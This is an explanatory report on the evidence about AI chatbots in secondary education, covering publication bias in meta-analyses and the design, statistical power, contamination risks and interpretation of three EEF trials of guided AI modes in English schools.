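Publication bias can make a tool that has no effect appear to have a large one. Suppose a chatbot makes no difference, and 100 teams each test it on 40 pupils, half with the chatbot and half without. In groups this small, a gain has to reach about 0.6 SD to be statistically significant. Two or three teams would probably find a gain that large by luck. If journals published only those results, the published studies would average more than 0.7 SD. With 400 pupils in each study, the same bias would produce an average of only about 0.23 SD.

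This example is extreme, but real studies show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* found an average effect of 1.216 SD in studies with small samples, compared with 0.547 SD in those with large samples. Small studies might also find larger effects because researchers can give each pupil more attention.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to correct for publication bias. They collected 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence that the bias was severe. Correcting for it cut the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.323. The average is little help to a teacher because results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD.

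*AIEd Research Weekly Update #2* (2026), a newsletter from AI in Education Knowledge Base, reports a similar correction in which a pooled effect fell from 0.86 to 0.26. These figures are not from Bartoš and colleagues, whose full analysis deserves more weight than the newsletter's one-line summary. A small benefit remained after both corrections.

Publication bias may not affect every subject equally. The programming meta-analysis found no sign of it, though the usual tests can miss it when there are few studies. In mathematics, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) pooled 15 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.31 SD. They plan to update their analysis as new research appears, which should make it more useful than a one-off review.

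#### Mistakes in the reviews

Some of the reviews themselves are also unreliable. O'Neill audited 14 of the 39 positive meta-analyses he had found and identified serious faults in all 14, including impossible statistics and references to nonexistent papers. Barshay reports that other researchers had cited the 14 more than 3,000 times. A Springer Nature journal retracted one meta-analysis of ChatGPT almost a year after publishing it, when two Norwegian scholars complained. Ben Williamson notes in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that hundreds of papers had cited it by then.

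Williamson, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, fears that technology companies will become the main trusted source of evidence because academics have produced poor evidence. His worry is reasonable, since Google's trials in Sierra Leone and Britain are better than most of the studies in these meta-analyses. It is also a good reason for an independent charity to pay for trials.

### The EEF's earlier trials of AI

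In the EEF's earlier AI trials, pupils did not use the AI themselves. Its ChatGPT trial involved 259 science teachers of Years 7 and 8 in 68 English schools. For ten weeks, one group had ChatGPT and a guide to using it. These teachers spent 31% less time preparing lessons and resources than the comparison group, saving about 25 minutes a week. Fesler and colleagues report that experts who judged the lessons without knowing how teachers had prepared them found no difference in quality.

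The teachers used ChatGPT for 39% of lessons in the first five weeks of the trial and 29% after that, but the time saved rose slightly, from 27% to 31%. They may have learned which lessons it was good for.

In the larger Aila trial, teachers with the tool spent about three-quarters as long on planning as the control group. The two trials' percentages apply to different amounts of work, because teachers without AI spent roughly 80 minutes a week on the preparation measured in the ChatGPT trial and 199 minutes in the Aila trial.

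Evidence that AI saves teachers time does not show that pupils still learn as much. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Sungu and others in Turkey, in which 193 teachers either had an AI assistant for a semester or worked as usual. The assistant had no significant effect on average exam scores, but it reduced pupils' motivation, and scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been less effective before the trial. Teachers mostly used it to produce materials and changed little of what it wrote. If teachers in England did the same, a trial that measured only planning time and lesson quality could miss the harm to pupils.

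### What is still missing

None of the 42 student studies combines English pupils aged 13 to 15, a current general-purpose chatbot and a delayed test without AI. Kreijkes and others studied English pupils of this age, but with an older chatbot. The British trial of LearnLM included these year groups, but tutors checked every message and the test was the next question on the platform.

The evidence gap is largest for disadvantaged pupils. Research on who gains from AI has mostly compared strong students with weak ones, with conflicting results. Gemini helped stronger pupils more in Sierra Leone, and in a study of programming students in Germany and the Netherlands, access to ChatGPT widened the gap between those who knew least and the rest. But in Taiwan, beginners and pupils at lower-ranked schools gained most when an AI tutor adapted the order of its problems to each pupil. A pupil on free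 school meals may be a strong student or a weak one, so none of these results shows how AI affects the gap between richer and poorer pupils in England.

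## The three trials that came out of the call

The three trials the EEF announced on 27 November 2026 are open to state-funded mainstream secondary schools. In two of them, researchers will test pupils a week or more after the pupils have worked with AI. Few earlier experiments tested anyone under 16 after such a delay.

| Lead team | Pupils and task | Groups | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
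| Verian | Year 9 maths homework over six weeks | Gemini's Guided Learning; usual homework support | In class | Up to 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 science revision | Guided mode of Copilot or Gemini; standard mode of either; revision without AI | Without AI, one to two weeks after a revision session | Up to 63 |
| University of Leeds | Year 9 biology | Learning with AI tools; learning without them | Around three weeks later | Up to 20 |

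The Education Endowment Foundation describes each trial in only two or three sentences. It does not say whether the researchers will randomly assign schools, classes or individual pupils, which tests they will use, or when the report on each trial is due. Study plans, project pages and information sheets for the trials do not appear to be available yet.

A head teacher could get a sense of what those documents might contain from the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, the project page for a trial in colleges. The Behavioural Insights Team will randomly assign subject departments either to receive guidance on planning lessons with Copilot or to carry on as usual. The page lists the subjects that qualify, the dates of the surveys and the payments, including up to £75 in vouchers for each teacher. A head would want similar details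 before giving up lesson time for one of the pupil trials.

When she launched the trials, Becky Francis said that most research so far had focused on how AI could support teachers. That is true of the EEF's own work but not of the wider field, since most of the strong studies in Stanford's library concern AI that students use. She also expressed concern about critical thinking, but the announcement does not mention testing it in any of the trials. The trials are meant to show what pupils can "apply" as well as what they remember, but whether they do will depend on the test questions. A maths test that repeats the homework problems with different numbers is much easier to prepare for than one with an unfamiliar problem.

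### Maths homework with Guided Learning

Verian, a research company formerly known as Kantar Public, will have some Year 9 pupils use Guided Learning for their maths homework while others get their usual support. In Sierra Leone, where maths scores rose, pupils used it in teacher-led lessons. A 13-year-old doing homework may have nobody nearby to explain a confusing hint or notice that they have given up.

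The trial should show whether Year 9 pupils would know more maths if their school gave them Guided Learning for homework. A head of maths could act on the result without knowing exactly what caused it.

"Usual homework support" could include a textbook, a website with videos, a parent or ChatGPT. If many control pupils already use a chatbot, Verian will be comparing Guided Learning with a mixture of other AI and no AI. The maths trial's result will depend partly on what pupils in England are using in 2027. The control teachers in the Aila trial were in a similar position to these pupils, but the Education Endowment Foundation says that in its ChatGPT trial, researchers asked the comparison teachers to plan without any AI tools.

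Even if no control pupil touched a chatbot, the trial could not show whether the guidance or the AI made the difference. Suppose pupils with Guided Learning average 53 marks and the control group averages 50. That three-mark gain combines the effect of having a chatbot at all with the effect of making it guide pupils:

guided − usual = (standard − usual) + (guided − standard).

Verian has not announced a group using Gemini in standard mode, so the middle figure will be missing. If such a group would have averaged 55, the chatbot added five marks and the guidance took two away:

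3 = 5 + (−2).

If it would have averaged 47, the chatbot cost pupils three marks and the guidance more than made up for it:

3 = (−3) + 6.

Verian would report the same three-mark gain in both cases. But in the first, a school might do better to let pupils use ordinary Gemini, while in the second it should worry about every pupil who turns the guidance off.

Pupils might also gain just by doing more homework. Some who usually skip it may try it with a chatbot, at least for six weeks. That would help them, but it would not show that Guided Learning teaches maths better than a worksheet. A school might get the same benefit more cheaply by chasing missing homework. Verian could look into this by recording how much homework each group finishes and how long it takes.

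Some pupils will hardly use Guided Learning, even if their teachers tell them to. In the Aila trial, researchers encouraged teachers to use the tool, but only 81% of them used it at least once. The intention-to-treat effect rightly includes non-users, because a school that adopts a tool will have them too. But a small average effect could mean either that Guided Learning does little for anyone, or that it does a fair amount for the pupils who use it and nothing for the rest.

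This matters especially for disadvantaged pupils. The EEF requires schools to have suitable computers and reliable internet, but its announcement does not mention equipment at home. A pupil who shares a phone with two brothers may use Guided Learning less than a classmate with a laptop. If pupils on free school meals gained less, Verian would need to know how often they had been able to use Guided Learning before concluding that it taught them less well. A school could improve access by lending out laptops or running a homework club, but this would not fix explanations pitched at the wrong level.

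### Science revision with three groups

In the science trial run by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), some Year 10 pupils will revise with a chatbot in guided mode, some with one in standard mode and some without AI. BIT can therefore compare the two modes with each other and each mode with no AI, which addresses a gap in the maths trial's design.

The table shows how a reader might interpret some possible results. "Higher" means a difference too large to put down to chance.

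| Result on the unaided test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Guided mode higher than no AI, standard mode lower | The guidance turns a harmful tool into a useful one |
| Both modes higher than no AI, and about equal | Pupils benefit from explanations on request, and the guidance adds little |
| Guided mode equal to no AI, standard mode lower | The guidance prevents harm but adds nothing, as in the Turkish experiment |
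| Standard mode higher than guided mode | Pupils learn more from a direct explanation than from hints |
| No clear differences | The modes matter little after one session, or the trial was too small to tell |

The fourth result would surprise many teachers, but it would fit what Cao and others found with American college students.

BIT's comparison of the two modes should be cleaner than the one in Turkey, where only the guided chatbot had teachers' notes. In the science trial, both modes will come from the same company's product. They may still differ in other ways, such as the length of their explanations or how often they include pictures, but pupils will face the same differences when they choose a mode for themselves.

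The trial uses two products, Copilot and Gemini, and the EEF has not said who will choose between them. The obvious arrangement is for each school to use the one it already has. BIT could then still fairly compare guided and standard Gemini, because chance would decide which pupils get which mode. It could not fairly compare Gemini with Copilot, because schools that pay for Google's software may differ from schools that pay for Microsoft's. An average across both products could also mislead. If guided mode raised scores by four marks in Gemini and by none in Copilot, and equal numbers of pupils used each, BIT would find an average gain of two marks, although neither product had that effect.

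How the pupils without AI revise matters just as much. A chatbot may struggle to beat answering practice questions from memory, but rereading a revision guide is much easier to beat. BIT could find a gain or a loss from the same chatbot depending on which method it gives the control group, so the study plan should describe that group's revision as carefully as it describes the AI.

#### One session and a year of habits

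The announcement refers to "a revision session", which suggests that pupils will use AI for revision only once. If so, BIT can find out what they remember from that session a week or two later, but it will learn very little about what happens when pupils revise with a chatbot every week until their GCSEs.

The error could go in either direction. Pupils may need time to get used to guided mode, as they seem to have done in Turkey and Sierra Leone, so a single session might test them when they use it least well. But any harm from relying on AI probably builds up slowly, as pupils get out of practice at planning their own revision, and that can't be measured in one supervised hour. Pupils may also behave unusually well while a researcher is watching.

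The way BIT assigns pupils will affect how easy the results are to interpret. If it divides each class into three groups, all three will have the same teacher and can sit the test on the same day. But the teacher would have to supervise three kinds of revision at once, and pupils without AI could see their neighbours' screens. Assigning whole schools would avoid both problems, and each group would have about 21 schools if all 63 places are filled. But schools might then test their pupils after different delays, such as seven days in one and 14 in another. BIT would need to keep the delays similar across groups, or differences in forgetting could be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

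In this trial, BIT will test software made by Microsoft and Google, so it will not be evaluating its own product. In the college trial, it will evaluate Copilot guidance that it wrote itself.

### Biology with and without AI

The University of Leeds will work with University College London and the National Centre for Social Research to compare how Year 9 pupils learn biology with and without AI tools. They will check what the pupils still know around three weeks later, the longest delay in any of the three trials. The team also aims to recruit the fewest schools.

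The comparison should show whether access to AI changes what pupils remember about a topic, but by itself it won't show which use of AI was responsible. One pupil might ask for a clearer explanation of photosynthesis and another might paste in the worksheet, and both would count as learning with AI. To find out which mental tasks pupils should keep doing themselves, the Leeds team would need to assign pupils to hand particular tasks to AI, such as recalling facts or writing explanations, or at least record what pupils asked it to do. The announcement does not name the tools or specify whether pupils will use them in guided or standard mode.

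The EEF says that the team will "test learning and retention around three weeks later", which could mean one test or two. With only a delayed test, nobody could tell whether pupils who used AI had learned less or forgotten more, which was a weakness of Barcaui's experiment in Brazil. Suppose pupils who used AI average 45% after three weeks and the others average 50%. If both groups had scored 60% on the first day, the AI users forgot more. If the AI users had scored 55% on the first day and the others 60%, the AI users learned less and both groups forgot the same amount.

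An extra test on the first day would settle this, but it would also be retrieval practice, so it might repair some of the damage the researchers were looking for. To avoid this, they could test pupils on half the material on the first day and the other half three weeks later, or give the first test to only some of the pupils, chosen at random.

The small number of schools may be weak evidence of a cross-over design, which the Education Endowment Foundation allowed in its call for bids. In a cross-over trial, each person experiences both conditions. One class might learn about cells with AI and photosynthesis without it, while another does the reverse. Researchers can then compare each pupil's results under the two conditions, which usually requires fewer pupils. But the first condition can affect the second. A pupil who has just spent a week getting quick answers from a chatbot may put less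 effort into the next topic, and the comparison would then understate the harm from using AI.

### Measuring whether pupils know when to use AI

The Leeds team will also explore how well pupils judge when to offload a task to AI. This may be the most useful part of the programme, because schools can choose which software they buy but have little control over when pupils use ChatGPT at home.

To measure judgement, researchers need to know what a pupil chose and what would have happened if they had chosen differently. They can't observe the alternative, because a pupil who has already studied cells with AI can't study them for the first time alone. Comparing pupils who chose AI with pupils who didn't would not work, since weaker pupils may be more likely to ask for help. But researchers can randomly assign some pupils to work alone and others to use AI, and use the average results to estimate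 how a similar pupil would have done either way. They can then let other pupils choose.

The EEF has not published the team's method, so this example is invented. Amina, a Year 9 pupil, has three topics to study and can choose whether to use AI for each. The table shows the average marks out of ten that pupils with similar earlier grades got on an unaided test three weeks later.

| Topic | After working alone | After using AI | Amina's choice | Her expected mark |
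|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Cells | 8 | 5 | AI | 5 |
| Respiration | 4 | 6 | AI | 6 |
| Photosynthesis | 7 | 6 | Alone | 7 |
| **Total** | **19** | **17** | | **18** |

Amina made the better choice for two topics out of three, which sounds respectable. The best possible choices would have given her 8 + 6 + 7 = 21 marks, so her one mistake cost three. She would have got 19 by never using AI. If she had tossed a coin for each topic, she could have expected

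(19 + 17) / 2 = 18 marks,

exactly what her own judgement earned her. Counting correct choices would therefore make her look better at this than she is, because she was wrong about the topic where the choice mattered most.

Researchers could also ask Amina to predict her marks. If she expected to score only 4 on cells without AI, when pupils like her average 8, she was underestimating herself and had a sensible reason to ask for help. Practice judging her own knowledge might then improve her choices, as it did for the adults in Ngai and Gilbert's memory game. If she correctly expected 8 and used AI anyway, she probably just wanted to finish, and a lesson on self-assessment would not help her much.

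The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. If the researchers marked the work pupils handed in on the day, and a current chatbot scored ten out of ten on every topic, a pupil who copied everything from it would appear to have perfect judgement about when to use AI. The measure makes sense for learning only if the researchers base it on what pupils can later do alone.

It would still be a rough measure. The averages come from pupils like Amina, and she might know far more about respiration than they do. Errors like this should matter less across hundreds of pupils, so the team could reasonably say that Year 9 pupils use AI too much for topics they already half know, but it should be wary of telling a teacher that Amina has poor judgement. Pupils also don't always choose between AI and no AI for a whole topic. Many start alone, get stuck on the second question and then open a chatbot,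 which may be better than either option in the table.

### Consent, age limits and safety

All the pupils will be above the current age of digital consent. If ministers raised it to 16, the teams would need a parent's agreement wherever an online service relies on a pupil's own consent. Google and Microsoft also set age rules, which can differ between personal and school-managed accounts. School-managed accounts would probably be safer, because a school can decide which features its pupils can use.

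Accepting a company's terms is different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. In school trials, the head usually signs up the school, and parents then receive information and can withdraw their child. The EEF says only that arrangements will vary between the projects. If a whole class uses Gemini for homework, a child whose parent refuses to share data with the researchers may still have to use it. The school would need to give that child something else to do without making the reason obvious to everyone.

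In the call, the EEF required full proposals to comply with data protection law and to specify the legal basis for using "special category" data, which includes information about health, religion and ethnicity. Even a maths trial could collect such data, because pupils can type anything into a chatbot, and one who is struggling with fractions may mention their dyslexia or a parent's illness. Transcripts are the best evidence of how pupils use AI and the most private data the researchers could collect. The teams could remove names and personal details from the transcripts before analysing them, and delete the originals afterwards.

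To use standard mode, BIT will presumably need to rely on one of the exceptions to the DfE's rule about withholding full solutions. Standard mode also raises an ethical question, because the Turkish experiment gives some reason to expect that pupils will learn less with it. A single revision session seems an acceptable risk, given that many pupils already use such chatbots unsupervised. Their teachers could also go over the material again after the test, since most of the GCSE exams will still be a year away.

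Verian's six-week homework trial carries less academic risk because pupils will use guided mode, but it is harder to supervise. The EEF expects schools to follow their usual safeguarding policies and meet "some additional requirements", which its announcement does not list. Those policies work best when an adult is in the room. If a pupil tells Gemini on a Sunday night that they are being hurt at home, a teacher may not find out until Monday, or at all, unless someone has arranged for the message to reach the school. Verian and the schools will need to agree before the trial starts who receives such alerts and how quickly they must respond.

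The call also allowed each study to have an independent advisory board to comment on the design, check the ethics and help deal with conflicts of interest. The EEF and the researchers would choose the members together, so the board would not be completely independent of either. A board would be particularly useful for the maths trial, given the EEF's separate grant from Google's charitable arm. The EEF has not announced whether any of the three trials will have one.

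## What the trials can detect and how outside AI use could blur them

A well-run trial can still miss a real effect if too few schools take part. The EEF's announcement does not give the smallest effect each of its three trials could detect, but readers can estimate it from the number of schools sought and a few assumptions about pupils' scores.

### Why pupils in one school resemble each other

Pupils in the same school tend to get similar marks because they come from the same neighbourhoods, have the same teachers and share disruptions such as a fire drill during the test. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ (rho), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between schools. If ρ were 1, every pupil in a school would get the same mark, and testing a second one would add no information.

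This matters most when researchers assign whole schools to a treatment. Suppose Verian tests 50 pupils in each of 51 schools for its maths trial, and ρ is 0.15. Its 2,550 pupils would then provide only about as much information as

2,550 / (1 + 49 × 0.15) = 305 pupils

who each came from a different school. One group might get more of the strong schools by luck, and testing extra pupils in those schools would not correct the imbalance. If Verian assigned pupils by chance within each school instead, both groups would contain the same mix of schools, and the differences between schools would cancel out.

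### The smallest detectable effect

Researchers plan a trial around its minimum detectable effect. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, defines this as the smallest effect that, if real, has a given chance of producing a statistically significant result. The usual choice is 80%. A manual by 3ie (2019), an organisation that supports evaluations in poorer countries, provides formulae for different designs. For two equal groups of schools, the answer is approximately

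2.8 × √(4(1 − R²)[ρ/J + (1 − ρ)/(Jn)]).

J is the total number of schools and n is the number of pupils tested in each. R² is the share of the variation in scores that pupils' earlier scores explain, assumed for simplicity to be the same between schools as within them. The 2.8 is 1.96, from the 5% threshold for statistical significance, plus 0.84, from the 80% chance of detecting the effect.

If earlier scores explain half the variation (R² = 0.5), Verian could detect

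2.8 × √(4 × 0.5 × [0.15/51 + 0.85/2,550]) = 0.23 SD

by assigning whole schools. If it assigned individual pupils within schools, the term ρ/J would drop out, leaving

2.8 × √(4 × 0.5 × 0.85/2,550) = 0.07 SD.

The table uses the same assumptions for all three trials. For the columns on disadvantaged pupils, the assumption is that these pupils make up a quarter of those tested.

| Trial | All pupils, assigned by school | All pupils, assigned individually | Disadvantaged pupils, assigned by school | Disadvantaged pupils, assigned individually |
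|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths, 51 schools | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Science, 63 schools, any two of the three groups | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Biology, 20 schools | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The smallest effect a trial can detect depends far more on the method of assignment than on the number of pupils. If Verian assigned whole schools and tested 200 pupils in each instead of 50, its detectable effect would only fall from 0.23 to 0.22 SD. Doubling the number of schools would lower it to 0.16 SD. Assigning whole classes would usually give a detectable effect between those of the two methods in the table, because classmates also resemble each other, especially in maths, where many schools group pupils by attainment.

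The science trial has the most schools but not the smallest detectable effect, because BIT has to divide them among three groups and any comparison between two groups uses only two-thirds of the pupils. If BIT applied a stricter threshold to account for making three comparisons, the smallest detectable effect would rise from 0.25 SD to about 0.29 SD. BIT would have only about a 57% chance of detecting a loss as large as the Turkish one (0.19 SD) if it assigned whole schools to groups, but would almost certainly detect it if it assigned individual pupils.

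The columns for disadvantaged pupils show whether a trial could detect an effect on those pupils alone. Detecting whether AI affects them differently from their classmates is harder, because both effects are uncertain. With 51 schools and pupils assigned individually, Verian could detect a difference between the two effects as small as about 0.17 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for the effect on all pupils. A trial that found "no significant difference" for disadvantaged pupils might have included too few of them to detect one.

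The Leeds team is unlikely to assign whole schools in its biology trial. With so few schools, the multiplier of 2.8 is slightly too low, and a more exact calculation gives 0.38 SD instead of 0.36. Earlier scores may also be less useful, since pupils in England take no national science test at the end of primary school. If those scores explained only a quarter of the variation, the smallest effect the team could detect would be about 0.44 SD if it assigned schools, or 0.14 SD if it assigned pupils.

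A trial that is too small can also overestimate an effect. If AI raised biology scores by 0.10 SD and the Leeds team assigned whole schools, only an estimate above about 0.25 SD would be statistically significant. Any significant gain would therefore be at least about two and a half times the true effect. In Schools Week, Haslam describes an EEF trial of a method for teaching writing that found an effect of 0.76 SD, the largest in any EEF project. A later, larger trial found 0.11 SD. Overestimation in the first trial may partly explain the drop, but schools may also have taught the method less well once more of them were using it.

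All these figures depend on assumptions, and the teams' own numbers should replace them as soon as they appear. The EEF's *Improving power calculations in educational trials* uses national records and earlier trials to estimate ρ and the correlations between test scores, and the EEF encourages evaluators to use these estimates. The EEF's *Evaluators Guide* (2025) requires evaluators to calculate sample sizes within a common statistical framework and get agreement before changing a trial's design.

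### When the control group uses AI too

Even a large trial will understate the benefit of guided AI if some pupils in the treatment group ignore it and some in the control group find it for themselves. Suppose that it raises the scores of pupils who use it by 0.20 SD, and that 80% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use it. The difference between the groups will be

(0.80 × 0.20) − (0.30 × 0.20) = 0.10 SD.

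If half of the effect disappears, a trial needs four times the sample to detect the rest, because the smallest effect it can detect shrinks only with the square root of the number of schools. Verian would need 204 schools instead of 51. If it assigned 51 whole schools, its chance of finding a significant result would fall from about 70% to 24%.

Verian could estimate the effect on pupils who use guided AI only because the trial gives it to them. It would divide the difference between the groups by the difference in their use:

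0.10 / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20 SD.

But dividing by 0.5 also doubles the margin of error, so a result that was not significant before will not become significant. The calculation also assumes that being in the treatment group affects scores only through use of the tool. That would be wrong if, for example, teachers in that group chased up missing homework more often. "Use" is also a crude category, since it groups a pupil who opened Gemini once with one who worked through every problem.

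Other chatbots can bias the result in the opposite direction. If half of the control pupils did their homework with an ordinary chatbot and lost 0.19 SD, as pupils did in Turkey, the control group's average would fall by about 0.10 SD. Guided Learning would look about 0.10 SD better than it would against pupils with no AI. This may still be the right comparison for a head teacher, because pupils will have ChatGPT whatever the school decides, but it would be weak evidence that AI helps pupils learn more than they would without it.

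The EEF (2019) makes a similar distinction in its *Classification of the security of findings from EEF evaluations*. Something both groups already use as part of normal schooling does not bias the comparison, but it changes what the result means and may make the effect smaller. Google has preliminary evidence of this from the University of Tokyo, where more than 300 students spent half a day on statistics. Those with ordinary online resources improved by 5.3 percentage points and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1, so the tool added 2.8 points.

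There is no good estimate of how many control pupils in England will use a guided mode. The Nuffield Foundation's *Experimentation to evidence*, a project on how schools can assess AI, reports that 80% of students aged 13 to 18 use AI tools in education. That figure covers every kind of AI, and the share who choose a guided mode is probably much smaller. The trial itself might increase that share, because pupils who hear that another class has an AI tutor may look for one.

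In BIT's trial of guidance on Copilot for college teachers, each college site receives £100 if the teachers who get the guidance do not share it during the trial, according to the Education Endowment Foundation. The payment is meant to limit contamination. Verian has no such control over who uses Gemini.

### Guided Learning in Google Classroom

On 3 November 2026, about three weeks before the EEF announced its trials, Google said it was adding Guided Learning to Google Classroom worldwide. Many schools use Classroom to set and collect homework. The feature is going first to schools that have already enabled Gemini, Rojas reported in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (2026).

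The effect on Verian's control group will therefore depend on the school. If an English school uses Classroom and has enabled Gemini, control pupils may find the tool Verian is testing in the same place as their homework. The release makes no direct difference to a school that uses Microsoft's software or has turned Gemini off. But pupils can also choose Guided Learning in Gemini itself, as Google's *AI and learning* explains, so the release mainly makes the tool easier to find.

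Google also plans to turn off Gemini, Gemini in Classroom and some other products for school pupils' accounts until an administrator turns them on, which could reduce contamination. Rojas reports that Google expects to do this in early 2027, which could be shortly before the trials or during them. Google has not yet given schools the details, and it describes the accounts as "K-12", the American term for school-age education, so English schools will need to check how and when the change applies to them.

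If it does apply, a control school could leave Gemini off and a treatment school could turn it on. This would be more awkward if Verian assigned pupils or classes within a school, because an administrator would have to give access to only some pupils. Verian would also have to make sure that treatment pupils kept access throughout the six weeks.

Schools may leave AI on if turning it off also removes Google Search. A Google vice-president told The New York Times that pupils will lose access to Search if their school bans the AI tools, because the two are "deeply integrated". Rojas describes this as a problem for American school districts. If the same rule reached England, few heads would give up Google Search to keep a control group free of AI.

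Verian can't stop pupils using their own accounts at home, but it can measure how often they do. It should record each school's Gemini settings before and after the trial, and ask pupils in both groups which tools they used for homework and in which mode. Recruiting only schools that had turned Gemini off would reduce contamination, but those schools might be unusually wary of AI, so the results might not apply to other schools.

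Assigning pupils within schools is probably still the better choice, even though it makes contamination more likely. In the earlier example, contamination and non-use cut an effect of 0.20 SD to 0.10, which a trial in 51 schools could still detect with pupils assigned individually. If Verian assigned whole schools, it would have less than the usual 80% chance of detecting even the full 0.20. However, a within-school trial might detect a real effect but underestimate its size.

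### What a security rating covers

The EEF rates how far readers can trust a trial's main result on a scale from zero to five padlocks. A randomised trial scores five for its design. It is also scored on the smallest effect it can detect and on attrition, the share of pupils lost between assignment and analysis. Its initial rating is the lowest of the three scores.

| Padlocks | Smallest detectable effect (SD) | Attrition |
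|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.20 or less | 0–10% |
| 4 | 0.21–0.29 | 11–20% |
| 3 | 0.30–0.39 | 21–30% |
| 2 | 0.40–0.49 | 31–40% |
| 1 | 0.50–0.59 | 41–50% |
| 0 | 0.60 or more | More than 50% |

Two reviewers then consider seven threats, including contamination, missing data and selective reporting, and can recommend removing up to two padlocks. The EEF settles any disagreement between the reviewers, hears the evaluator's response and decides the final rating.

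If the EEF used this scale for the new trials, the assumptions above would give the maths trial four padlocks if Verian assigned schools and five if it assigned pupils. The biology trial would get three and five, respectively. Absences could lower either rating. If 15% of pupils missed the biology test three weeks later, that trial could get at most four padlocks, however many schools took part. Barcaui's experiment in Brazil lost 29% of its students and could have got at most three.

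Under the rules, a gap of more than 0.1 SD between groups' earlier scores also counts as a high risk. The Gemini classes in the Sierra Leone trial started 0.17 SD behind, so the trial would have lost at least one padlock even though the researchers adjusted for the gap.

A trial can get a high padlock rating even if its test measured nothing important. The rating mostly concerns whether the treatment caused the difference in scores, and the EEF leaves readers to judge whether the finding applies to their own schools. A trial of one revision session could get five padlocks for a short quiz the following week. The scale can also be too harsh on short tests. The EEF accepts that narrow tests matched to a lesson may produce larger effects than broad ones, so a trial able to detect 0.30 SD may be big enough for a test on cell division, but it would still get only three padlocks.

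The padlock security rating normally covers only the main outcome for all pupils. A finding about disadvantaged pupils could appear in the same report without a rating, unless the researchers had made it the main analysis. The Education Endowment Foundation gave both its ChatGPT and Aila trials a "high" security rating, although teachers in Aila's control group were free to use other AI. Readers should therefore check what the control group did as well as the rating.

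### Months of progress

The EEF converts effect sizes into months of progress to help schools interpret them, as it explained in Tes' *The EEF view*. Its conversion table uses these bands for small gains and the same bands with a minus sign for losses.

| Effect size (SD) | Months of progress |
|---:|---:|
| −0.04 to 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.10 to 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.19 to 0.26 | 3 |
| 0.27 to 0.35 | 4 |
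| 0.36 to 0.44 | 5 |

The full table reaches 12 months at 0.96 SD, so a year's progress is roughly one standard deviation on the EEF's scale. But the education researcher John Hattie equates 0.4 SD with a year of learning, according to the blog post *It's time we changed*, while 0.4 SD is five months in the EEF's table. The 0.258 SD gain in Sierra Leone, which Google described as 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning, would be three months on the EEF's scale.

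No single conversion from effect sizes to months of progress suits every age. Bloom, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions*, found that American pupils' yearly progress on national tests, measured in standard deviations, was much smaller for teenagers than for young children. An effect of 0.20 SD may therefore represent more than three months of normal progress for a 14-year-old and less for a six-year-old.

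Converting scores to months makes even less sense for a short test on one topic. If pupils who revised photosynthesis with a chatbot for an hour scored 0.20 SD higher on 20 questions about it, the table would convert that gain to three months' progress, although they would not have learned three extra months of science. For the science and biology trials, the EEF would do better to report how many more questions pupils answered correctly.

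Teachers like having effects reported as months' progress, but this seems to make effects look larger. Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021), in *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, showed 250 teachers in England five descriptions of the same effect, 0.15 SD, without telling them it was the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, teachers rated its effectiveness at 4.89 when they read that pupils had made two extra months' progress, and at 4.19 when they read that 56% of pupils had beaten the control group's average. On the national maths test for 11-year-olds, the effect was a rise from 105.0 to 106.1 points out of 120.

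### How to read a null result

A null result, meaning one that is not statistically significant, does not by itself show that a treatment failed. In a weak design, the 95% confidence interval could nearly always include zero even when the treatment worked, according to lecture slides from Northwestern University. The narrower the interval, the more possible effect sizes the trial has ruled out.

Suppose Verian finds a gain of 0.02 SD. If it had assigned 51 whole schools, the 95% interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.18, or from two months lost to two months gained on the EEF's scale. If it had assigned pupils within schools, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.07, or from no change to one month gained. The EEF could report both results as "zero months' progress", but only the second would give a school good reason to think the average effect of offering Guided Learning was small.

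Even the narrower interval describes the effect of offering Guided Learning, not of using it. If the share of pupils using it were only 50 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, the interval for the effect on pupils who used it because of the trial would be twice as wide, from about −0.06 to 0.14.

With three groups, it is easy to misread a mixture of significant and null results. Suppose BIT assigned whole schools and obtained these results:

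| Comparison | Difference (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guided mode against no AI | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Standard mode against no AI | 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.29 |
| Guided mode against standard mode | 0.08 | −0.09 to 0.25 |

The direct comparison in the last row is consistent with guided mode being much better than standard mode, no different or slightly worse. The results therefore wouldn't support a newspaper report that guided mode works and standard mode doesn't, even though only the first interval excludes zero.

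## How the findings will reach schools and policy

The EEF will publish a research report on each trial, but most teachers will probably hear about the results through shorter guidance, colleagues or a new rule at their school. Suppose BIT finds that Year 10 pupils who revised with a chatbot in standard mode scored 0.10 SD lower than pupils who revised without AI, while guided mode made no difference. The EEF could advise teachers to recommend guided mode to pupils who would use a chatbot anyway. A head of science could add this to the revision guide, the DfE could consider it when revising its safety standards, and Google or Microsoft could make guided mode the default for teenagers. The EEF can't require any of them to follow its advice.

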